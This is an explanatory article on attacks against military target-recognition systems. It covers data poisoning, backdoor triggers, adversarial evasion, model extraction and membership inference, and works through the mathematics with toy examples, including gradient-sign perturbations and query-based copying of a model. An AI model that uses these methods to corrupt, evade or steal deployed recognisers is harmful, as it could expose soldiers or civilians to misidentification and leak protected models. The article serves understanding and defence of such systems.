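# Data poisoning, evasion, model extraction and membership inference against military machine-learning systems

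## Target recognition and the four places where it can be attacked

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and identifies military objects, such as tanks or missile launchers, in data from a camera, an infrared sensor or a radar. Most current systems use neural networks, which engineers train on many labelled pictures of tanks, for example, instead of writing in a description of a tank. This training exposes the software to attacks that ordinary programs do not face. An enemy can corrupt the training pictures (data poisoning), change what the sensor detects when the system is in use (evasion), work out the criteria the network learned (model extraction), or find out whether a particular picture was in the training set (membership inference).

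The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count more than 11,000 papers on it from 2021 to July 2024. Many experiments use stored images and a model whose details the experimenter has. An army that faces an enemy's recogniser usually has neither, so the main question for military use is how far laboratory results hold on the battlefield.

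### How engineers build and maintain a recogniser

Developers first decide what the system has to find, such as all enemy armoured vehicles or one type that one country uses. They then collect images of those vehicles in different light, from different angles, partly hidden, and through more than one kind of sensor. Besides daylight and infrared cameras, they often use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a radar on a moving platform that builds an image from many echoes and works at night and through cloud.

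People then label the images, marking where each vehicle is and what it is. This takes a great deal of labour. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, invited bids for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years (NGA, 2024). Enabled Intelligence, a company founded in 2020, won it, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. The quantity of images is also a weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) point out that analysts cannot check that every collected image really shows an enemy vehicle, or that the collection covers the full range of types.

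In training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network, compares the network's answers with the labels, and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the error. Over many rounds, the parameters come to encode whatever features separate a tank from a lorry in those images. The developers then test the finished model on labelled images they kept out of training. A good score shows that the model works on images like those in the collection. If every tank in the collection shares some accidental feature, the test images will probably share it too, and the test will not show whether the model relies on it.

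The finished model may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. An attacker only has to change one label to fool a classifier. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, so to hide a tank the attacker has to suppress every box that would have covered it.

Testers usually score a detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 percent. They count a box as correct if its label is right and it overlaps a human-drawn box by a set amount, often half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. Each box also has a confidence score, and with a lower cut-off for accepting boxes, the detector finds more objects but also produces more false boxes. Average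 precision reduces this trade-off to one number for one kind of object, and mAP is the mean over all kinds. A fall in mAP after an attack may therefore come from missed vehicles, boxes around nothing or wrong labels, so a commander cannot tell from mAP alone whether a particular tank would have gone unseen.

After testing, the model goes into service on a drone, a vehicle or a server. It is soon retrained, because enemies bring in new equipment and users find mistakes. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's objectives more feedback from analysts to its models and a pilot scheme for accrediting computer-vision models. Each retraining uses new data that an enemy could corrupt. Between missions, copies of the model are stored on hardware that an enemy might capture or break into.

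### Target recognition in use in 2026

The best-known American programme is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. The name now covers a set of computer-vision models and a much broader software platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has run the computer-vision work since January 2023. Its models detect and identify objects in imagery and video and pass the detections to other military systems. NGA says it has helped military commands reach goals that include accuracy equal to or better than human performance, but it gives no test results.

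Palantir built the platform, the Maven Smart System. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports for commanders (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). An agreement in October 2026 opened it to every Marine Corps unit. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, during the conflict with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Harper quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

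These numbers show how widely the platform has spread, but they reveal much less about image recognition because none of them separates targets found by a vision model from those found through intelligence reports or other sources. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes AI in the Iran war as a means of synthesising intelligence, helping to prioritise targets and assembling strike packages, all of which can be done without using a neural network to recognise targets in images.

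The technology is less mature on smaller weapons. The US Army calls it *aided* target recognition because the software proposes targets and a soldier chooses among them. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), the Army's own account, describes a small drone that takes off, flies to an area, searches it without a pilot and sends the targets it detects to a map on an infantry squad's existing devices. The Army had not yet fielded this system in August 2025. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, has since reported a test with an operational unit and plans for a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains these models on imagery from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets, which is relevant to some of the attacks below.

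The Pentagon is also looking for recognition software to help vehicle gun turrets, and later soldiers' rifles, hit small drones. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) reports that the system has to tell a drone from a bird and that the solicitation requires a human in the loop. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a drill with Maven at an exercise in Morocco, where a person also approved the target. An officer there said a decision that might once have taken two or three hours had taken three minutes.

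### Four attacks on a hypothetical recogniser

Starck and colleagues, who worked at the Army Cyber Institute, explain the attacks using an imaginary system that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. They follow it from data collection to maintenance and show what an enemy might try along the way. The example is only an illustration, as they did not build the system or try the attacks on a real one.

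Poisoning comes first, while the recogniser's makers are still collecting images. An enemy that knows someone is photographing its vehicles paints red stars on those it suspects are under surveillance, so that the model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When war comes, the enemy sends out vehicles without stars to avoid detection, or paints stars on civilian vehicles so that the recogniser classifies them as combatants.

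In this story the enemy never touches the data set or its labels. The other side's analysts photograph real tanks and correctly label them as tanks. Vassilev and colleagues use the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels. Poisoning is more powerful when the attacker also controls them. The stars on civilian vehicles come close to a backdoor, which an attacker plants by poisoning the model. The model then behaves normally until a chosen mark, the trigger, appears. To use a backdoor, an attacker must influence both the training data and the scene where the trigger later appears.

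An evasion attack changes the scene in front of the sensor without altering the model. Suppose developers trained a recogniser on tanks in desert camouflage. An enemy that knows this can repaint its tanks in woodland colours, and a scouting system that uses the recogniser may then fail to report them.

Researchers usually use "evasion" more narrowly. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, evasion produces an adversarial example, an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's answer. The attacker computes the alteration for that purpose, either as faint changes to pixels or as an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that disrupts the model when it appears in the scene. A woodland paint scheme doesn't qualify because it isn't computed to change the model's answer. It works because the training data lacks pictures of tanks painted that way, and the model's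 makers could fix this by collecting some.

In model extraction, which Starck and colleagues call reverse engineering, the enemy sends out different types of vehicles and watches which ones draw a response. This takes time and the enemy may lose vehicles, but it gradually reveals what the recogniser treats as a threat. Encrypting the model's files doesn't prevent this, because the enemy learns from behaviour alone. The enemy might also capture a drone carrying the model, or break into a network that holds it, and then query the model at leisure.

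Membership inference targets the training data. Suppose the recogniser's makers trained it on classified images of a new enemy weapon. The enemy presents images to the model and studies its outputs to try to find out whether pictures of the weapon were in the training data. The enemy would learn from a positive result that the weapon is no longer secret.

The attacks differ in the access they demand and the harm they do:

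| Attack | What it targets | Access the attacker needs | When it happens | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data, and through them what the model learns | Influence over some training images, or over the scenes that the images show | Before training or retraining; the damage appears in use | Integrity |
| Evasion | The answer of a trained model | Control over what the sensor sees | In operation | Integrity |
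| Model extraction (reverse engineering, model stealing) | The learned criteria, or a working copy of the model | A way to present inputs and observe outputs, or possession of the hardware | In operation, or in storage and maintenance | Secrecy of the model |
| Membership inference ("inference attack") | The record of what the makers trained the model on | A way to present inputs and observe outputs, and a candidate image to test | Any time after training | Secrecy of the training data |

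Integrity here means that the model gives the answers its makers intended. Vassilev and colleagues call secrecy "privacy" and include both model extraction and membership inference under it, although they note that traditional computer security would use the term "confidentiality". They add availability, which an attacker harms by making a system useless or too slow. Poisoning can also harm availability if the attacker corrupts enough of the training data to ruin the model.

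The word "inference" is confusing because the field uses it in two senses. Engineers say that a model performs inference whenever it processes a new input, so an "inference-time attack" is an attack on a model in use, most often evasion. An "inference attack" is an attempt to deduce something about the training data. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) uses both senses within a few pages, and military authors often write "inference attack" where computer scientists would write "membership inference".

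### What the attacker knows

Attackers with the same access to a sensor can differ greatly in what they know about the model behind it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute which change to an image will most disturb the model's output. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the general design of the network but not its parameters.

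Vassilev and colleagues grant that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical, since an attacker can mount them through the interface that any user has. That reasoning applies poorly to a military recogniser, though it fits a commercial internet service that will answer thousands of queries from a stranger. The enemy has no account on the recogniser, can query it only by moving real objects in front of its sensors, and may never learn the result, because a drone that flies past a tank could have failed to recognise the tank or had other orders.

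Pauling and colleagues explain that an attacker who cannot see inside the target model can train a surrogate to imitate it, using either the target's answers to queries or the same training data. Because the attacker knows everything about the surrogate, they can make a white-box attack on it and then use the resulting images or patterns against the real target. Researchers call it transfer when an attack made on one model also works on another. Transfer makes evasion conceivable against a system that the enemy has never seen from the inside, and the military threat depends partly on how reliably attacks transfer between unlike models.

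An attacker who captures a drone or obtains a good copy of the model moves from black-box to white-box conditions, so Starck and colleagues warn that model extraction makes the other attacks easier to develop.

### Misses and false alarms

An attack on integrity can produce two kinds of error. In a miss, or false negative, the system fails to report a real tank. In a false alarm, or false positive, it reports a tank where there is none or mistakes a bus for one. Here, evasion means any change to the scene that makes a trained model miss or mislabel an object, though some writers, including Pauling and colleagues at one point, use the word only for misses.

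An attacker who causes a miss protects a particular vehicle for as long as the miss lasts. False alarms waste the defender's attention and ammunition, and a steady stream of them can lead users to stop relying on the system. They can also direct fire at civilians, as in the story of the red stars. Defenders cannot fix both errors by adjusting the cut-off for reporting a target, because lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms.

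Pauling and colleagues also divide attacks that change a label into targeted attacks, which push the model towards one chosen wrong answer, and untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer and are easier to carry out. For a tank crew trying to survive, any label that would not draw fire is enough.

### How far the comparison with military deception holds

Starck and colleagues compare poisoning with Operation Quicksilver, a deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies created a ghost army under General George Patton to mislead the Germans about where to concentrate their defences. The ghost army corresponds to the poisoned data, German analysis to the model, and the placement of the defences to the model's output.

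Data poisoning resembles the ghost army's deception in method, since in both cases one side arranges for the other to gather false evidence itself. The effects are less alike. The ghost army misled German analysts about one situation without changing how they reasoned, which is closer to evasion, where an unchanged model receives a false input. Poisoning changes the rule the model applies to every later case, and each copy of the model contains the error until someone finds it and retrains the model.

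Camouflage is a better match for evasion, since both aim to defeat an observer by changing how an object looks. But Starck and colleagues note that the adversary now targets a model's perception instead of a human's, and what deceives a network need not deceive a person. A bright printed patch might hide a vehicle from a detector while drawing the eye of anyone watching the video. An army observed by both people and software has to deceive both, so a pattern computed against software alone may be poor camouflage.

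### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can explain mathematically why an attack works and, for some defences, prove a limit on the damage if the attacker stays within stated bounds, but such proofs are scarce. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the strong security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so most defences are trusted because they have worked in practice and may fail against a new attack.

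Yu and Chopra, in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Army's engineering research centre, altered the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic models of two armoured vehicles, the M2 Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier. They photographed the models with a smartphone and studied how the changes degraded a neural network's performance. A repeatable laboratory experiment like this can show that a change in appearance is enough to confuse a network, but not what would happen with a full-sized Bradley seen by a military sensor from several kilometres away.

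Outdoor trials add the effects of distance, weather, viewing angle and imperfect print and paint. They cost more, so experimenters can try fewer variations, and they often still attack a model they chose themselves. Observations from war involve a real enemy and real sensors, but causes are hard to establish. When a drone fails to strike a vehicle with a strange pattern on its roof, an outsider can seldom tell whether the cause was the pattern, smoke, jamming or an ordinary error, and the people who know have reasons not to disclose it.

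Experts can assess questions that nobody has tested in public, and some can draw on classified experience. Their judgement is only as good as the reasons behind it, which readers often cannot inspect. The armoured-vehicle example from Starck and colleagues is evidence from expert judgement.

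## The mathematics of the four attacks

This section gives a short mathematical statement of each attack and illustrates it with a recogniser small enough to work through by hand. The numbers in the examples are invented.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The recogniser multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant b, the bias:

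s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

The recogniser reports a tank when the score s is above zero. Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and the bias −0.5. The picture x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the recogniser reports a tank. Pictures that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

Many models turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where e is about 2.718. Here σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model gives a 60 percent probability of a tank. A model that applies the logistic function to a linear score is called logistic regression. It is far simpler than a neural network, but much of its mathematics also applies to neural networks.

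### Evasion

An attacker who wants to hide the tank looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. Christian Szegedy and co-authors posed this problem for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which gave adversarial examples their name. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes their problem as:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² subject to C(x′) = t, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1

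Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, C(x′) the label the model gives it, and t the label the attacker wants. ‖x′ − x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The condition C(x′) = t is hard for a computer to handle directly, so Szegedy and co-authors replaced it with a penalty, L. They minimised c‖x′ − x‖² + L(θ, x′, t), where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is small when the model favours label t, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. They varied c to find the smallest change that still produced label t.

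An attacker can use a model's gradients to find inputs it misclassifies even when the model is not a deep network. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used a gradient-based method to test several common classifiers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reports that the earliest evasion attacks were on email.

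For the four-pixel recogniser, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary can be calculated exactly. It is parallel to the weight vector w, and its length is the score divided by ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 0.4/√10, or about 0.13. Changing the pixels by (−0.08, +0.04, −0.04, +0.08) brings the score to zero, and any further change in the same direction makes the recogniser miss the tank.

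Researchers often use a different limit, under which no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). Changing pixel i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, so the whole picture loses:

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄|)

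In the example the absolute weights add up to 6. With ε = 0.1 the score falls by 0.6, from 0.4 to −0.2, and the recogniser misses the tank. With ε = 0.06 the score can fall by at most 0.36, so no change within that limit can hide this tank. Researchers have extended guarantees of this kind to some neural networks.

Real pictures have far more pixels. In one with 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, the absolute weights add up to 500. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so each step between levels is 1/255 of the range. If the attacker moves every pixel by one level in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 500/255, or about 1.96. A tank that scored 1.5, a probability of 82 percent, drops to −0.46, or 39 percent, although nobody looking at the picture would see a difference.

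Random noise of the same size as a computed change barely affects the score, because the effects of the individual pixels mostly cancel. If each pixel moves one level up or down at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift from the computed change. Camera noise may therefore leave a recogniser unaffected even when a computed change of the same size would defeat it.

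Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general form. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. They tested this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white.

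#### The gradient-sign step

A neural network has no single list of weights for its pixels. It stacks many linear sums, with a non-linear step after each layer, and the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the picture. But an attacker who knows the parameters can compute the effect of a very small change to each pixel. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, for picture x with true label y. Its gradient, ∇ₓJ, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the network as linear around x and took one step:

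η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the error. This is called the fast gradient sign method, and it needs one pass of backpropagation, the calculation used in training. For the four-pixel recogniser, the method gives (−ε, +ε, −ε, +ε), which is the best possible change because it is exact for logistic regression.

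For deep networks it is an approximation, but it still causes many errors. A maxout network misclassified 89.4 percent of MNIST digits altered with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A related network misclassified 87.15 percent of images altered with ε = 0.1 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Goodfellow and colleagues had both networks' parameters and altered stored images directly.

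They took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation, which assumes that the original and altered pictures lie in the same linear region. It reports that a network's response changes slope more often in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. This finding undermines the theory of why the step works but doesn't change the measured error rates.

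#### Repeating and projecting the step

If the slope changes along the way, one large step can overshoot. Consider a network with a single pixel and the score:

s(x) = 0.58 − x + 3 · max(0, x − 0.6)

The term max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common non-linear step. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 0.5 the score is 0.08, which the model classifies as a tank. From there the score falls as the pixel gets brighter, so the gradient-sign method brightens it. With ε = 0.2, one full step reaches x = 0.7, where the score is 0.18, which makes the tank easier to recognise. Two steps of 0.05 reach x = 0.6, where the score is −0.02, and the attack succeeds.

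Projected gradient descent repeats small steps in this way:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P[ x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ]

The attacker starts at the original picture or a random point near it, computes a new gradient at each step k, and moves each pixel by α, which is smaller than ε. The projection P brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and co-authors with a repeated version of the gradient-sign method in 2016, and *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019) describes projected gradient descent as stronger than the single step. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker steps to reduce the loss for that label.

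Developers can use the same formulas for a defence called adversarial training, in which they attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment, this cut the error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The test used the same single-step attack as the training, so the result is not evidence that the model resists the repeated attack.

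#### Patches and unknown models

The arithmetic is the same for an adversarial patch, except that the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In the 10,000-pixel example, suppose a patch covers 100 mid-grey pixels and turns each one black or white, a change of 0.5. The score moves by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, more than it moved with the invisible change to the whole picture.

The methods above all need the gradient. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) sorts evasion attacks by what the attacker has when the gradient is unavailable. An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel at a time and noting how the score changes. For a 10,000-pixel picture, each estimate takes 10,001 queries, one for the original picture and one for each pixel. Other attacks use only the final label.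 Some compute the change on a surrogate model, without querying the target, and rely on the change also fooling the target.

In the four-pixel example, the attack transfers whenever the surrogate's weights have the same signs as the real recogniser's. A surrogate with weights (1.5, −0.5, 1.2, −1.8) therefore gives the same step as the real recogniser. If the surrogate had the wrong sign on the fourth pixel, the step with ε = 0.1 would lower the real score by only 0.2, and the recogniser would still detect the tank. Szegedy and co-authors found that attacks often transfer between real networks, even when the networks have different numbers of layers or were trained on different examples.

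### Data poisoning

Unlike an evasion attacker, who faces a fixed model, a poisoner has to predict how the model will change. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, write training as θ ← train(f, X, y, r), where f is the model design, X the examples, y their labels, r some randomness and θ the resulting parameters. They say an attacker can add examples, alter existing ones, or tamper with the training procedure itself, which they consider very hard to counter.

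For an attacker who adds examples, the problem has two levels:

choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, P is the planted data, and D ∪ P is the two combined. L is the defender's training loss. A measures how far the resulting model does what the attacker wants, such as missing one type of tank. The attacker chooses P at the outer level, and the defender trains the model at the inner level. To test a candidate P exactly, the attacker has to train a model on D ∪ P. The search therefore takes a lot of computation for large networks, so attackers use approximations. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year review by Biggio and Fabio Roli, treats both evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems.

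Research on poisoning also predates the interest in deep networks. In *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020) credit Barreno and co-authors with showing how an attacker who knows a model can shift the distribution of its training data. Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov later attacked support vector machines, a type of classifier common before deep networks.

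#### Moving an average

The inner level is easy to solve when training consists of taking averages. Suppose an infrared recogniser measures engine heat on a scale from 0 to 10. The tanks in its training data average 8 and the lorries average 4. It assigns a new vehicle to the nearer average, so its boundary lies halfway, at 6, and it classifies a test vehicle with a heat of 6.5 as a tank.

The enemy now plants a share a of the examples in the lorry class, all with heat v. If μ is the clean average, the new average is:

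(1 − a)μ + av = μ + a(v − μ)

The lorry average moves by the planted share times the distance of the planted points from the old average, v − μ, and the boundary moves half as far. To get the test vehicle misclassified, the enemy has to push the boundary past 6.5, which means pushing the lorry average past 5. The sensor reads no higher than 10, so v − μ is at most 6 and the planted share must exceed one sixth. With 10 of 100 examples planted at a reading of 10, the lorry average becomes 4.6 and the boundary 6.3, so the test vehicle still counts as a tank. With 20, the average becomes 5.2 and the boundary 6.6, so the vehicle counts as a lorry.

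The enemy could do this without changing any labels, by putting heaters on its own lorries while the other side is photographing them. But it would have to heat more than one in six of the lorries in the collection, and analysts might notice. Developers could also replace the average with the median (the middle value), because extreme readings shift it much less. Some defences come with a proven limit on what a given number of planted examples can do.

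#### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor needs fewer planted examples because it uses a feature that is rare in clean data. Suppose the recogniser has a second measurement, which is 10 when a painted mark is present and 0 otherwise. It still assigns each vehicle to the class with the nearer average, now in two dimensions. Before the attack, tanks average (8, 0) and lorries average (4, 0).

The enemy paints the mark on 10 lorries of average heat, out of the 100 lorries in the training set, and analysts correctly label them as lorries. The lorry average becomes (4, 1), and the boundary for unmarked vehicles moves only from 6 to about 5.9, so the test vehicle with a heat of 6.5 still counts as a tank. A check on ordinary vehicles would probably find nothing wrong.

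In wartime the enemy paints the mark on an ordinary tank, which the recogniser represents as (8, 10). Its squared distance is 0² + 10² = 100 from the tank average and 4² + 9² = 97 from the lorry average, so the recogniser classifies it as a lorry. The ten planted examples, which were too few to move the ordinary boundary past the test vehicle, are enough to hide a marked tank. This is a numerical version of the painted stars in the Army Cyber Institute's scenario, with the marks on lorries instead of tanks.

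### Model extraction

To extract a model, the attacker sends inputs to a target f, collects its outputs, and builds a copy f̂ that agrees with f on as many inputs as possible. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, distinguish between building a copy that does the same job well and building one that reproduces the original's outputs on all inputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) calls the second aim functional equivalence and defines it as f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible x. The two networks can still differ internally, for instance in the order of their neurons.

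#### Solving for a logistic model

A logistic regression with d features has d weights and one bias, which makes d + 1 unknowns. If it returns the probability p, the attacker can undo the logistic function:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The attacker chose x and knows p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that d + 1 queries are both necessary and enough, provided that no equation repeats what the others already contain. The four-pixel recogniser takes five:

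| Picture sent | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | w₃ = 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.076 | −2.5 | w₄ = −2 |

The number of queries depends only on the model's size, so the attacker would need five answers even if the defender had trained the model on millions of pictures.

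If the recogniser returns only "tank" or "no tank", each answer shows only which side of the boundary a picture lies on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary. The all-black picture gives "no tank", and the picture with the first pixel white gives "tank", so the boundary lies between them. Ten queries, each halving the interval, locate it at a brightness of 0.25, to within 0.001. This gives the equation 0.25w₁ + b = 0, which fixes the ratio of w₁ to b. Four such searches, or about forty queries, recover all the ratios. They can't recover the overall scale, because doubling every weight and the bias changes no label. An evader doesn't need the scale, since it doesn't affect where the boundary lies.

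The gap was larger for the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Recovering a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average when the model returned probabilities. When it returned only labels, recovery took about 2,050 queries with a line-search method that Lowd and Meek had devised in 2005 and tried on spam filters. A faster method used 827 queries on average to build a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99 percent of tested inputs. Tramèr and colleagues also copied a digit recogniser through Amazon's online service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, although they had set up the target themselves.

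#### What changes for deep networks

A deep network's outputs still give equations in its parameters, but the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them by training a copy to match the outputs, which can yield a close but inexact copy. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96 percent of the test data. Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on model stealing and defenses against it, and found that most attacks train a substitute in some form.

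Exact recovery instead uses the points where a ReLU network's slope changes. The network is linear as long as none of its neurons switches on or off, and its slope changes where one does. In the one-pixel network used earlier, the slope is −1 below x = 0.6 and +2 above it. An attacker can find the kink at 0.6 and the slope's jump of 3 from the outputs alone, and these give the neuron's threshold and the size of its weight. The kink does not show the weight's sign, which determines on which side of 0.6 the neuron is active. In a deep network, the attacker has to determine this sign for every neuron in a layer before moving on to the next layer.

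Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this two-step method in 2020, drawing on techniques for analyzing ciphers. According to Liu and colleagues, the three recovered an MNIST network with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries (2^21.5). But the work needed to find signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and the method stalled after about three layers. Liu and colleagues recovered networks with eight hidden layers, though with only eight neurons in each. Recovering one of these, trained on CIFAR-10, took more than 900 million queries, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036 percent on about 73 percent of the input space. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, their attack stopped at the seventh layer.

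That attack uses raw scores with 64-bit precision. When the network returns only labels, the attacker cannot observe slopes and has to look for bends in the decision boundary. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented what it called the first attack to achieve functional equivalence from labels in theory. Later work reduced the work required in most steps from exponential to polynomial, so that it grows as a fixed power of the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that observing it switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposed recovering such neurons through the next layer instead.

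In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) combined that technique with a new way of finding signs and reported the first complete label-only recovery of trained deep networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and recognised digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Recovery took about 5 billion queries for four layers and about 106 billion for six. At a thousand queries a second, the four-layer networks would take two months and the six-layer networks more than three years.

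The four-layer networks have about 13,500 parameters, whereas a modern object detector has millions. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's layout and can send any input, and that the target is a fully connected ReLU network that calculates with high precision. Research has begun to relax some of these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) infers the layout during the attack, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. For an evasion attack, however, an enemy needs only a surrogate with roughly the right gradients, which takes far less effort to build than an exact copy.

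### Membership inference

Statisticians would treat membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses about a particular picture:

H₀: the model trained without this picture
H₁: the model trained with it

The simplest membership inference test labels a picture as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Training reduces the loss on training pictures, so it tends to be lower for them than for new ones. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) credits this test to Yeom and co-authors (2018). With a threshold of 0.1, a picture of a tank whose correct label gets a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05, so the test labels it as training data.

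But some pictures are easy to classify, so a model may give 0.95 to a clear side view of a common tank that it has never seen. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used one threshold for all pictures, and that adjusting the threshold for each picture greatly improves the results.

To make that adjustment, an attacker can use shadow models, a technique from Reza Shokri and co-authors' early work on membership inference. The attacker trains many imitations of the target, some with the picture in question and some without it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built the likelihood-ratio attack on this idea. It converts the model's probability for the correct label to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)) and compares two densities:

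Λ = density of φ among models trained with the picture / density of φ among models trained without it

The attacker declares the picture a member if Λ exceeds a threshold. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) justifies using a ratio by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, which implies that no other test finds more true members at the same rate of false alarms. This holds only if the densities are correct, and in practice the attacker estimates them, usually by fitting bell curves to the shadow models.

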